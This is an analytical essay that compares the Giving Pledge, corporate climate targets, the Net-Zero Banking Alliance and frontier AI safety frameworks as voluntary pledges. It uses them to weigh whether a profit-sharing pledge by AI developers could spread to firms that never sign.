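Signatories of the Giving Pledge promise more, at least on paper. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and the investor Warren Buffett launched it in August 2010 with 40 signatories. According to *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Institute for Policy Studies, signatories promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, either while alive or by will. The promise has no legal force, and the organisers don't track what anyone gives. Signatories publish a letter on the Pledge's website and can attend a yearly gathering at a luxury resort, as Kommersant's *Миллиардер, не филантроп, плейбой* notes.

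Signatures came quickly at first. CNN counted 96 people who signed in the first two years, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *لماذا تخلى مليارديرات «تعهُّد العطاء» عن خطة لوارن بافيت للتبرع بمعظم ثرواتهم؟* (2026). The total reached 256 individuals, couples and families by July 2025, including 62 from outside the United States. The organisers announced 11 new names that year, and with less than a month of 2026 left, the website showed only four more.

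The total kept rising, but so did the number of people who could have signed. The table uses Collins and colleagues' US figures, which count a couple or family that signed together as one. The last row is calculated from those figures.

| | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| American billionaires | 404 | 876 |
| Those who had signed | 57 | 110 |
| Share who had signed | 14% | 13% |
| Those who had not signed | 347 | 766 |

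Over fifteen years, the signatories' share of American billionaires didn't grow, while the number who hadn't signed more than doubled. A norm cascade would have raised the share, so selection explains the flat figure better. Perhaps one in seven or eight very rich Americans is inclined to make this kind of promise, and the Pledge gave them a way to make it.

The signatories' own explanations also suggest personal conviction. Hans Peter Schmitz, a scholar of nonprofits whose work Collins and colleagues cite, analysed the letters and found that signatories most often wrote of gratitude to society and of how their families had raised them. Many also wanted to avoid harming their children with too large an inheritance. But people who signed because Buffett had telephoned them, or because a rival had signed, would have had little reason to say so in a public letter, so the letters can't rule out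 influence.

A decline in Buffett's recruiting may explain part of the slowdown. *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as 'Billionaire Backlash' Grows* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Buffett, who died in December 2026, wrote to the *New York Times* that year that he still contacted possible members, but only on a minor scale in recent years. More than a hundred billionaires joined in the first five years, and only a few dozen in the latest five. If signatures fell because one man was recruiting less, the Pledge never got past the stage at which advocates have to win over each adopter.

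### What signatories have given

Collins and colleagues measured fulfilment by dividing each signatory's lifetime gifts by the sum of those gifts and the person's remaining wealth. Of the 32 original American signatories who were still alive and still billionaires, only Laura and John Arnold had passed the halfway mark. They had given about $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, which puts them at 62%. The average for the 32 was 17.8%. To reach half, the others would have to give another $367 billion, nearly as much as all individuals in the United States give to charity in a year.

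This result is too harsh. Anyone who gives away enough money stops being a billionaire and drops out of the group of 32. Collins and colleagues name seven original signatories who fell below a billion dollars largely because of their giving. These seven may well have kept their promise, but the calculation excludes them. Living signatories who have given little haven't broken the promise either, because the terms allow them to leave the money in their wills.

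Signatories who have died are a fairer test. Of 22 such Americans, Collins and colleagues count eight who gave at least half of their wealth and 13 who didn't, though some estates were still unsettled. The average share given was 43%. Chuck Feeney, a co-founder of the Duty Free Shoppers chain whose example helped inspire the Pledge, gave away his whole fortune of $8 billion. These figures need some caution because they are inconsistent. Eight and 13 make only 21, and the review puts the combined wealth of all 22 at $43.4 billion but that of 14 among them at $59 billion. It still seems likely that many signatories died without doing what they had promised, and that nobody could make their heirs do it.

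One reason is that the fortunes grew faster than the gifts. The combined wealth of the 32 rose by 283% between 2010 and 2025, or about 9.4% a year compounded. If someone with $10 billion in 2010 had earned that return and given nothing, they would have had about $38 billion in 2025, and the gift needed to meet the promise would have risen from $5 billion to $19 billion. A donor can defend the delay because charities would eventually get more, but every year of waiting raises the amount the donor must eventually give. The wealth of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, who signed in 2010, has risen more than fortyfold. The owner of an AI company could be in the same position after a windfall.

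Giving such sums away well is also hard. Buffett wrote that he had considered various grand plans for his giving and that they "did not prove feasible" (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026 he gave his three children until the end of 2034 to distribute his remaining shares, a deadline the Pledge did not require. With that deadline, his estate will be the largest test of the Pledge so far.

Much of the money that signatories have given has yet to reach a working charity. Of an estimated $206 billion from the original signatories, about 80% went to private foundations, mostly ones that they or their relatives control. In 2023, foundations set up by living signatories paid out a median of 9.2% of their assets, well above the 5% the law requires. But the donor's family still controls when the money is given and for what.

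The public also pays for part of each gift through lost taxes. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) puts the subsidy at up to 73 cents for each dollar that an ultra-wealthy American donates. The actual figure depends on what the donor gives and when. A pledge fulfilled through tax-deductible gifts would therefore share less of the donors' wealth than its headline percentage suggests, because the government would have collected some of the money anyway.

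The Pledge's organisers judge it by a different standard. A spokesperson quoted by Asharq Al-Awsat said that the initiative had changed the norms of generosity and that it helps members give more effectively by learning from peers and experts. Buffett called it "quite a success" in a message to the *New York Times*. The Institute for Policy Studies is a progressive group that wants stricter laws on charitable giving, so it has some interest in showing that a voluntary promise fails. But Collins didn't want the Pledge to close when he discussed the findings in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025). Only the claim about norms concerns outsiders, and counting what signatories gave can't confirm or refute it.

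### The backlash

From 2024, some of the people the Pledge was meant to attract turned against it. That year the letter from Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, disappeared from the Pledge's website without explanation. Two years later he said on a podcast that much charity does harm. In 2025 Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle and one of the earliest signatories, announced that he was "amending" his promise so that money could go to his own research institute and to for-profit ventures, which the Pledge doesn't cover.

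The investor Peter Thiel went further and campaigned against the Pledge. He told the *New York Times* in March 2026 that he had privately urged about a dozen signatories to withdraw, and that most of those he had talked to at least regretted signing. He had also warned Elon Musk that his fortune might go to left-wing charities chosen by Gates. The head of the Pledge replied that no money goes through it to the Gates Foundation and that the organisers don't direct anyone's giving. Musk's name was still on the list of signatories in December.

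Thiel is not a neutral source, but if he is even partly right about the regret, the most likely reason so few people have left is that leaving is embarrassing. Journalists noticed when one letter disappeared from a website with more than 250 signatories, whereas billionaires who have never signed seldom have to explain themselves. The Pledge may therefore put some pressure on its signatories, though not enough to make them pay quickly, and almost none on outsiders. A cautious executive who saw this would conclude that it is safer never to sign.

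Other critics thought the social reward for signing had disappeared. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, quoted in Kommersant, described an old bargain in which a founder grew rich, gave the fortune away and won public admiration. Now, he complained, people assume the rich give only for the tax deduction. Aaron Horvath, a sociologist who has studied the Pledge, told the *New York Times* that billionaires now feel they can keep making money without "this charity charade". The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *Good Riddance to the ‘Giving Pledge’*, welcomed the decline and called the promise a vote for image over substance.

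The praise seems to have faded, but blame for refusing to sign doesn't seem to have replaced it. Critics have directed much of their blame at signatories instead, for giving slowly or to the wrong causes.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, explained the Pledge's early success differently. He said at a conference that billionaires had signed in a panic after the financial crisis because they feared the public would come after them with pitchforks, and he dismissed the initiative as well meant but vague. His theory fits the rush of signatures in 2010 and the later decline, but so does the one about Buffett's telephone calls. If Bessent is right, that would be bad news for AI pledges, because developers who make promises out of fear of public anger over lost jobs might stop making them once the anger died down.

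### Owners of AI companies

Several owners of leading AI companies have signed the Pledge. Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, joined in 2010, and Musk, who controls xAI, also signed early. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed in 2024. His co-founder Greg Brockman, whose fortune exceeds $25 billion by Bloomberg's estimate, hasn't signed, and neither has Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Yet Amodei and his co-founders say they will give away 80% of their stakes in the company, a larger share than the Pledge requires.

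So a list of signatories doesn't reliably show which AI founders have promised the most. It is also weak evidence of peer influence. Brockman didn't sign even though his colleague Altman did, but this is a single case and Brockman may have his own plans. Amodei may have taken the general idea of a public promise from the Pledge, or arrived at it without influence from other billionaires.

Even if every founder signed, the Pledge would not cover much of an AI windfall, because it applies only to a signer's own wealth. Investors who hadn't signed would keep their part of the profits. Companies in the Five Percent Club gave a share of their pre-tax earnings before paying any dividends, so shareholders who had promised nothing also contributed. A company pledge therefore binds more people than a founder's pledge, even if the founder pledges a far higher percentage.

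### Neighbours and strangers

A company in the Five Percent Club with $200 million of pre-tax profit in a year owed $10 million. If it gave $4 million, anyone who knew the figures could see the shortfall within months. A member of the Giving Pledge can't visibly fail until the estate has settled, perhaps forty years after signing. Because anyone can leave money by will, an outsider who has given nothing so far looks the same as a signatory who hasn't given yet, and critics of the outsider have no missed payment to point to.

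The two groups also differed in who met whom. The Giving Pledge's gatherings bring signatories together with each other about once a year. In the Twin Cities, executives of generous companies lived and did business alongside executives of ungenerous ones, and charities asked both for money. When Galaskiewicz asked prominent residents in 1981 and 1989 which company was most generous, Dayton-Hudson came first both times. The head of an ungenerous company would have known that people were comparing it with Dayton-Hudson.

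Some very rich people do face this kind of pressure at home. Many heirs are pressing their parents and grandparents to give their fortunes away faster, according to Fore (2026), in *Philanthropy leader at Warren Buffett and Bill Gates’ Giving Pledge says children*. Heirs can raise the subject repeatedly and in person, which a website can't do. But this pressure comes from within a single family, and founders whose children want to keep the money will feel pressure not to give it away.

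AI developers resemble the Minneapolis companies in some ways. There are few of them, several are headquartered around San Francisco, and their staff know one another. Marquis and Tilcsik (2016), in *Institutional Equivalence*, a study of corporate giving, argue that companies in the same industry and city give each other an especially clear standard of comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic fit that description, so if one pledged a yearly percentage, the other would find it awkward to ignore.

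The comparison fails because AI developers compete with one another more directly than the Minneapolis companies did. Prominent residents of the Twin Cities most often named a retailer (Dayton-Hudson), a manufacturer (3M) and a computer firm (Control Data) as generous or successful, and any of these could give more without losing customers to the others. AI developers compete for the same investors and engineers, and a rival that gives nothing can spend the money it keeps on computing power.

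The donors also benefited from their giving. Large companies in the Twin Cities gave about 70% of their contributions to charities in Minnesota, where their executives and employees could use the hospitals and theatres that the money supported. Most of the people AI puts out of work will live far from any developer's headquarters. A local culture of giving might lead a San Francisco company to give generously in San Francisco, but a truck driver in another state or country would receive none of that money.

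### What outsiders gave

Neither pledge has clearly changed what outsiders gave. The evidence is stronger for Minneapolis, where corporate giving was among the highest in the country and Galaskiewicz found that company donations were correlated with personal contact. The 2% tier suggests that some companies would give a smaller fixed amount even though they would have refused the original terms. But the local business leaders he studied used their influence through friendship and reputation as much as through the club, and could perhaps have done the same without any pledge.

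The evidence on the Giving Pledge is mostly anecdotal, and it points to generous non-signers whose giving has no obvious connection to the Pledge. The investor George Soros, who has given on a large scale since 1984, never signed. *Forbes* estimates that he has given away 76% of his fortune, against 30% for Buffett (Fortune, 2026). Michael and Susan Dell, who haven't signed either, gave $6 billion for children's investment accounts, and Bessent praised their gift as more concrete than the Pledge. However, Business Standard's *How Warren Buffett made philanthropy the new endgame for billionaires* quotes Scott Curran, a consultant on philanthropy, who said that Buffett had made people talk about what society should expect of the very rich. That is plausible, but such talk could lead to higher taxes as easily as to larger gifts.

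According to the 2025 review by Collins and colleagues, 13 of the 50 largest American donors of 2024, as ranked by the *Chronicle of Philanthropy*, had signed the Pledge, and 37 hadn't. Dividing these counts by the number of American billionaires in each group gives about 12% for signatories and at most 5% for the others, so signatories were at least twice as likely to be among the top donors. This comparison is crude because it doesn't match the two groups on wealth or past giving. The difference could be due to selection, since people who already meant to give had the most reason to sign.

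Even a good matched study could miss the Pledge's effect on outsiders. Suppose signatories raised their giving from 2% of their wealth a year to 4%, and their example led outsiders to do the same. A researcher who compared the two groups afterward would find equal giving and conclude that the Pledge had done nothing, even though it had doubled giving in both. To detect an effect on outsiders, researchers would have to compare outsiders who had close friends or business partners among the signatories with outsiders who had none. Galaskiewicz made roughly that comparison among companies in one metropolitan area when he asked which chief executives knew the philanthropic leaders.

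## The spread and partial retreat of corporate climate targets

Corporate climate targets have spread much further than either giving pledge. They were once rare, but within about ten years most of the world's largest listed companies had one. As with a sharing pledge, the company bears a cost while people outside it get most of the benefit, and for most companies the promise has been voluntary. Some companies have since retreated, most visibly in 2025, when the main climate alliance of banks collapsed.

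### What a company promises

Companies sort their greenhouse gas emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what a company emits itself, for instance from its furnaces and trucks. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, heat and steam it buys. Scope 3 covers its other indirect emissions, from the production of its raw materials to the use of its products. A *science-based target* is a promise to cut some or all of these emissions by a set date, at a pace consistent with an international climate goal such as holding warming to 1.5°C. A *net-zero target* is a promise to bring emissions close to zero, often by 2050, and to remove from the atmosphere as much as the company still emits.

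The main validator of corporate climate targets is the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi). Its founders include the environmental charity WWF and CDP, a nonprofit whose platform companies use to report their emissions. *Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021) describes SBTi's procedure at the time. A company signed a letter promising to set a target and had 24 months to submit one, which SBTi checked before publishing it. SBTi's approval means the target is ambitious enough, but the company may still miss it. An equivalent for AI would be an independent body that decided whether a sharing pledge was large enough before the developer could advertise it.

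Many companies skip validation and announce their own targets, so the wording matters a good deal. An *absolute* target limits total emissions, while an *intensity* target limits emissions per unit of sales or output. Suppose a company emits 100 tonnes and promises to cut its intensity by 20%. If its sales then double, it can keep that promise while emitting 160 tonnes.

### Growth since 2015

The table gives figures from the *Trend Tracker* published by SBTi (2026). They leave out financial institutions and small and medium-sized businesses.

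| End of year | Companies with a validated target | Of these, with a net-zero target |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | none |
| 2020 | 515 | none |
| 2021 | 865 | 6 |
| 2022 | 1,187 | 84 |
| 2023 | 1,866 | 312 |
| 2024 | 2,936 | 980 |
| 2025 | 4,299 | 1,729 |

Including the smaller businesses and financial institutions, the total was 9,764 at the end of 2025, up 40% in a year, and it passed 10,000 in January 2026. Adoption varies widely by country. About 70% of the companies in France's main share index have SBTi targets, compared with roughly 39% of the S&P 500 and 4% of the companies in the main Chinese index. But the number of Chinese companies with validated targets nearly doubled in 2025, from 312 to 598.

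The share of companies in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest listed companies, with a net-zero target of some kind rose from about 21% in December 2020 to 62% in September 2025. The number of companies with a target rose from 417 in December 2020 to 702 by June 2022, according to Sustainable Investor's *"Significant Share" of Firms Lacking Emission Reduction Targets*. It reached 1,245 by September 2025, according to Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025), which counts public promises whether or not anyone has validated them. Because the list stays at about the same length, these counts are a better measure than those for the Giving Pledge, whose pool of possible signatories was growing.

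The same figures allow a rough test of Finnemore and Sikkink's claim that norms tip at about a third. Net-zero targets passed that mark around June 2022. Companies on the list added about 190 targets a year in the eighteen months before then, and about 170 a year in the three years or so afterwards. Growth was fast throughout but slowed slightly after the supposed tipping point, as one would expect if the companies most willing to sign had mostly done so by 2022. A cascade that began well before a third had joined would also fit.

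Company size seems to matter as much as the passage of time. Tonello (2026), in *Emission Impossible*, reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, against 34% of the Russell 3000, a broader American index that includes nearly all of them. That implies that only about a quarter of the smaller companies disclosed one. More journalists, analysts and campaigners watch big companies, but these companies can also better afford the staff to set a target, so pressure doesn't explain the whole gap.

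The gap between the 84% and SBTi's 39% suggests how much imitation dilutes a promise. More than half of the S&P 500 companies with a climate target have none that SBTi has approved. These companies have clearly accepted that a large company should have some target, but not that an outsider should check it.

### How the targets reached reluctant companies

Scope 3 gives a company a reason to care what outsiders do. A clothing retailer's suppliers' emissions count towards its total even if those suppliers have promised nothing, so the retailer may be unable to meet its own target unless they cut theirs. H&M has promised that its whole supplier base will use renewable electricity by 2030, a commitment that NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025) lists among its notable examples. A textile mill that never set a climate target may have to change how it buys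 power or risk losing H&M's orders. SBTi also accepts targets under which a company commits to getting a certain share of its suppliers to set science-based targets, which makes recruiting outsiders part of keeping the pledge.

*Engaging Supply Chains in Climate Change* (Jira and Toffel, 2013), the best-known study of how suppliers respond, used data from a CDP programme through which multinational companies asked thousands of suppliers in 49 countries about their emissions and climate plans. Suppliers were more likely to answer if more of their buyers asked, and if those buyers seemed likely to use the answers. Suppliers in profitable industries, or in countries that regulated greenhouse gases, were also more likely to answer. The first result suggests that several buyers asking together have more influence than one, which is encouraging for anyone trying to reach firms that haven't signed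 a pledge. But the suppliers were only giving information, which is far cheaper than cutting emissions, and cheaper still than giving up profits.

Sharing pledges have no equivalent of scope 3. If a bank buys AI services from a developer that keeps all its profits, the bank's own accounts look no worse. Someone would have to create that link, for example by persuading large customers to promise to buy only from developers that share. The buyer also needs bargaining power. H&M can usually find another mill, but a customer that depends on the most capable AI system may have no alternative, and the developer that captures a windfall is likely to be the one selling that system.

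Investors can also press a company by filing resolutions for shareholders to vote on at its annual meeting. Reid and Toffel (2009), in *Responding to public and private politics*, studied whether large American companies disclosed their climate strategies to CDP. A company was more likely to disclose if shareholders had filed an environmental resolution against it or against another company in its industry. The threat of state regulation had a similar effect, even when legislators were targeting a different industry.

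The effect on companies in the same industry is some of the most direct evidence that pressure on one firm can influence another. This is probably because managers who see a resolution against a rival expect to be next. However, shareholders may file more resolutions in industries where climate is already becoming an important issue, and companies in those industries might have disclosed more anyway. *Shareholder Activism and Firms’ Voluntary Disclosure of Climate Change Risks* (Flammer, Viswanathan and Toffel, 2019) later also found that environmental activism by shareholders led companies to disclose more, especially when institutional investors were behind it. Both studies measured disclosure, and a company can disclose its emissions without reducing them.

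The evidence on formal targets is more mixed. Bolton and Kacperczyk conclude that pressure from institutional investors helps get companies to commit. Yet in their data, companies with more institutional owners were less likely to commit to CDP. Within an industry, companies with more concentrated ownership were more likely to commit. Perhaps a few large investors can press a company effectively, while many small ones each leave the work to the others. If so, a developer with a few major backers would be easier to press than one whose shares were widely held after a stock market listing.

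Companies also seem to respond to their peers. Bolton and Kacperczyk found that the larger the fraction of an industry that had already committed, the more likely the remaining companies were to commit the following year. In some of their comparisons, the effect also grew as more companies joined. This acceleration disappeared when they compared each company only with itself over time, but the basic link between peers remained. A shared cause, such as a new regulation or a big customer common to the whole industry, could still explain part of that link.

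### Which companies committed

Despite this pressure, the companies that signed tended to be those that could sign easily. In Bolton and Kacperczyk's data on about 17,000 listed companies in 66 countries from 2011 to 2019, companies with lower emissions were more likely to commit than similar companies in the same industry. Companies with targets emitted more than those without, but they were mostly bigger. A given company was also less likely to commit when its own emissions were higher. A one-standard-deviation rise in its direct emissions went with a 25% lower chance of committing through CDP and a 20% lower chance through SBTi.

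Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict this. They used a language model to find climate pledges in news articles and concluded that about 8% of listed American companies had made one, and that these companies were larger and more polluting than the rest. The two results may be compatible. Power companies are more likely to make pledges than software firms, which hardly need them, but among power companies, the cleaner ones may be more likely to pledge. Bolton and Kacperczyk found some of the highest rates of commitment among multi-utilities, which supply a mix of services such as gas and electricity. Oil and gas companies committed much less often.

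The developer that expects the largest windfall is in the same position with sharing pledges as the heaviest emitter is with climate targets. If developers behave as these companies did, those with poor prospects will sign first and the likely winner will hold out.

High emissions made a company significantly less likely to commit in North America and Asia, but not in Europe. Bolton and Kacperczyk suggest two reasons: the responsible investment movement started earlier in Europe, and Europe's emissions trading system had already imposed some discipline on heavy emitters. If the second explanation is right, a law helped bring the least willing companies into a voluntary scheme. But formal national commitments seem to have discouraged corporate ones. Once countries had turned their intentions into official commitments under the Paris Agreement, companies based there were less likely to make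 their own, perhaps because they thought the government was now handling the problem.

Companies that committed seem to have changed their behaviour a little. Bolton and Kacperczyk matched each one with an uncommitted company of similar market value in the same industry. The committed companies cut their direct emissions more in the year after committing, but the difference had mostly gone after three years. Intensity targets had no detectable effect. Total emissions of all listed companies, including those without targets, had hardly changed, and the published version of *Firm Commitments* still finds only a small overall effect. It concludes that the campaigns attracted willing companies and met more resistance from those that most needed to cut.

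The promises also became easier to keep in some ways. Between 2011 and 2019 the average promised cut rose from 18.5% to about 30%, but the time companies allowed themselves rose from roughly five years to more than eleven, so the promised pace fell from nearly four percentage points a year to under three. Companies also tended to measure their cuts from a year of unusually high emissions, and the heaviest emitters did this most. A sharing pledge that covered only profits above some baseline would give firms the same incentive to choose a high baseline.

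### Targets that fell due in 2020

Most climate targets are still years from their deadline, so it is hard to say whether companies will keep them, but a large group of targets expired in 2020. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, later published in *Nature Climate Change*, Lu, Kim and Jiang looked for the results of 2020 targets set by 1,041 companies. Of these companies, 633 (61%) reported reaching their targets and 88 (8%) reported missing them. Lu, Kim and Jiang could find no result for the other 320, almost a third.

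*How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) gives Finnair as an example of a company whose climate target disappeared. In 2017 the airline announced that it would cut its emissions intensity by about 17% from the 2013 level by 2020. In 2020, its financial statements did not mention that target but included two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

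The companies that stopped reporting on their targets had usually done worse than those that continued. The researchers could estimate progress for 117 of them that had set absolute targets, and 63% of those would have missed. If the same share of all 320 missed, about 290 of the original 1,041 companies failed, or 28%, rather than the 8% that reported failing. This is a rough guess, since the rest of the 320 may have performed differently. The pandemic also cut emissions in 2020, which probably helped some companies meet their targets, so more might have failed if their targets had been due in a normal year.

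Lu and colleagues found press coverage of only three of the 88 companies that reported missing a target, and all three had already admitted it in their own sustainability reports. Only 16 companies said plainly in such a report that they had missed or failed. The researchers found no significant reaction in share prices or trading volumes, and no significant harm to the companies' environmental ratings or the tone of their press coverage. Critics could not easily have drawn attention to the companies whose targets disappeared, because the agreement under which CDP supplied the data prevents the researchers from naming them.

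Announcing a target, by contrast, brought considerable attention, and rating agencies treated it as a good sign. Bauer and colleagues found that pledges raised American companies' share prices, and that the effect lasted. A company can therefore benefit as soon as it announces a target and face almost no penalty if it misses it. This probably helped the targets spread, since companies risked little by setting them. Bauer and colleagues are more optimistic. They regard the pledges as credible, and the companies in their sample did go on to cut emissions.

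The result makes reputational damage a weaker threat for sharing pledges. A firm that hasn't signed can easily escape pressure by promising something distant and then letting the promise lapse. Publishing a list of the companies whose pledges had come due, with the amount each had paid, would make this much harder. Such a list would be easier to organise for half a dozen AI developers than for a thousand companies.

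### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

A bank's own offices emit very little, but the businesses it finances may emit a great deal, so a bank with a serious net-zero target has to care about its borrowers' emissions, as H&M has to care about its mills'. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's finance arm, asked its members to bring the emissions from their loans and investments to net zero by 2050. AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reported that the alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak. A steelmaker that had never made a climate promise might then have found that most of its potential lenders wanted one.

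There is little sign that banks' climate commitments changed the behavior of the companies they lend to. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used records of bank lending across Europe to compare banks that had made climate commitments with banks that had not. The committed banks did not withdraw credit from polluting companies any faster than the others, and their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets of their own. Lenders can make demands of companies that have made no pledge, but they may prefer to keep the customer when their own promise is vague and its deadline distant.

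The departures began in the United States, where the six largest banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, left the alliance between early December 2024 and early January 2025. Donald Trump had just won the presidential election on a promise to expand oil and gas production. Banks in Canada and elsewhere then left too, as ESG Dive (2025) describes. In April the alliance tried to keep its members by giving them more flexibility in its guidance on climate targets, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025), but banks kept leaving, and by August HSBC, Barclays and UBS had also gone.

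On 27 August 2025 the steering group asked the remaining members to vote on replacing the alliance with guidance that any bank could use. UNEP FI (2025), the UN finance body, presented this model as the best way to keep supporting banks. The members approved the change, and the alliance closed on 3 October. A sister group for investment managers had suspended its activities earlier that year, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left it.

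The order of the departures looks like Granovetter's cascade in reverse, with each exit making the next one easier. Once the largest American banks had left, a Canadian bank that stayed would have faced a political risk in the American market that its rivals had escaped. But all of these banks do business in the United States and faced the same hostile lawmakers there, so many of them might have left regardless of what the others did. Probably both the earlier exits and the shared political pressure contributed. The European banks waited more than six months after the last big American exit, more than enough time to see what had become of the alliance.

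### The antitrust threat

Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the alliance lost members as some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law. In 2022, nineteen state attorneys general had already demanded documents from the six big American banks about their membership, and some Republican-led states passed laws to deny public business to financial firms they considered to be boycotting fossil fuels.

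The legal argument rests on the difference between one bank's decision and an agreement among banks. Any one bank may refuse to lend to coal mines, because the mines can go to another bank. If most large banks agree to refuse, the mines may be unable to borrow anywhere, and American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The banks could reasonably answer that each member set its own targets and chose its own customers, and no court had ruled against them when the alliance closed. But a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times its losses, and even a company that has done nothing wrong has to pay to defend itself in an investigation. A bank could remove most of that risk by resigning, and it would give up few benefits.

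A joint sharing pledge by AI developers would carry less legal risk than the alliance if it only committed each developer to give away part of its profits, because that excludes nobody from the market and fixes no prices. The risk would grow with any term meant to bind firms that never signed. If the signatories also owned most of the world's large data centres and agreed not to rent them to a developer that refused to share, this would look to a court very much like competitors boycotting a rival. So would an agreement among competing investors to fund only signatories.

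A large customer or investor can get around this by setting its own conditions without agreeing them with its competitors, and a legislature can do so by exempting an arrangement or imposing the duty itself. But a single investor has less power than several, as Jira and Toffel's study of suppliers showed for buyers, and a legislature willing to pass an exemption could probably pass a tax instead.

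The banks' experience also suggests that acting as an alliance can itself attract political attacks. An official can investigate a single organisation with a membership list more easily than attack 150 separate climate policies one at a time, and resignations from the organisation make news. AI companies that jointly promised to share their wealth would have to expect the same treatment from any government that objected to where the money went.

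### What survived

Banks could leave the alliance and keep their own targets, as Citigroup, Morgan Stanley and Barclays said they were doing when they left. In February 2025, about two months after resigning, Wells Fargo dropped its goal of net-zero lending by 2050. A bank outside the alliance can later revise its target with much less publicity than a resignation attracts, and given the results for 2020, it would be unwise to treat the other three banks' statements as settled.

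Outside banking, the retreat has been smaller than headlines suggested. The number of American companies on the Forbes list with net-zero targets rose from 279 to 304 in the year to September 2025, according to Net Zero Tracker, even though the federal government had abandoned its own target. John Lang, who leads Net Zero Tracker, said in a statement published by the Blavatnik School of Government (2025) that backtracking was "confined to fossil fuels and their financiers". Serious climate targets also cost these companies the most.

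These totals may overstate companies' current commitment, however. A company that signed SBTi's letter could take up to two years to submit a target, so some of the targets SBTi validated in 2025 reflect decisions boards made before the American election. Net Zero Tracker also reports that companies are setting new targets more slowly than before. Nearly a third of the Forbes companies with net-zero targets, 385 of 1,245, had no plan for reaching them. Some of these companies may abandon their targets without announcing it, and would still be counted until somebody checked.

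Corporate climate targets survived the withdrawal of the big American banks partly because the practice did not depend on them. A Japanese manufacturer with a European customer, for example, still had to consider that customer's scope 3 target. Sharing pledges among AI developers would not have such a broad range of supporters. If the two or three best-known signatories withdrew, hardly any would be left whose conduct an outsider could feel obliged to match.

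## Frontier safety frameworks after the 2024 Seoul commitments

AI developers have already taken part in one attempt to spread a voluntary promise across their industry, though that promise was about safety, not money. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Since January 2026, California has required every large developer of the most powerful models to have one, including those that never promised to.

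One company's policy became a legal duty for its rivals within 28 months. That is encouraging for those who hope to spread a sharing pledge, because many of the same companies would have to sign it. But developers give up much less by adopting a safety framework, which takes some staff time and occasionally delays a release, than by signing a sharing pledge, which takes part of their profits.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

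On 21 May 2024, the first day of an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the best-known American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. It also lists Mistral AI from France, Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

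Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would measure severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. If a company couldn't keep the risks below its own thresholds, it promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, signatories also promised to assign staff and resources to this work and to be suitably open about it with governments and others.

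The commitments carried no penalty, and developers had been slow to keep an earlier promise. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four developers had agreed to let government testers examine new models before release. By late April 2024, three had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

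Some who welcomed the Seoul commitments already saw them as a step towards law. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said they would help lay the foundation for national regulation, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that regulation would have to accompany them.

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. The last additions to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) came on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened.

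### Who published a framework

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023 and has tracked them since. The table summarises the December 2025 version of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's running list.

| | Published a framework | Had not published one |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 original signatories | 10 | 6 |
| The 4 later signatories | 2 (Magic, NVIDIA) | 2 (01.AI, MiniMax) |
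| Companies that never signed | 0 | not counted |

The six original signatories in the right-hand column are IBM, Samsung, Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM did publish a summary of its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Ten months after the deadline, none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Neither had Mistral, the leading developer in France, the country that hosted the summit where the frameworks were due.

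The zero in the bottom row is the figure most relevant to whether pledges can bind companies that never signed them. All twelve companies that had published frameworks had signed the Seoul commitments. If non-signatories had also felt expected to publish, at least one might have appeared on METR's list.

The timing also suggests that the summits had more influence than peer example did. METR's first study of these policies, in August 2024, described three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve in its March edition, shortly after the deadline, and still twelve in its December edition. If peer example had set off a cascade, the nine new policies would have drawn in more companies during the rest of the year. Perhaps no company outside the pledge joined in because few of them were building models powerful enough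 to need a framework, but that doesn't explain why eight signatories still hadn't done what they had promised.

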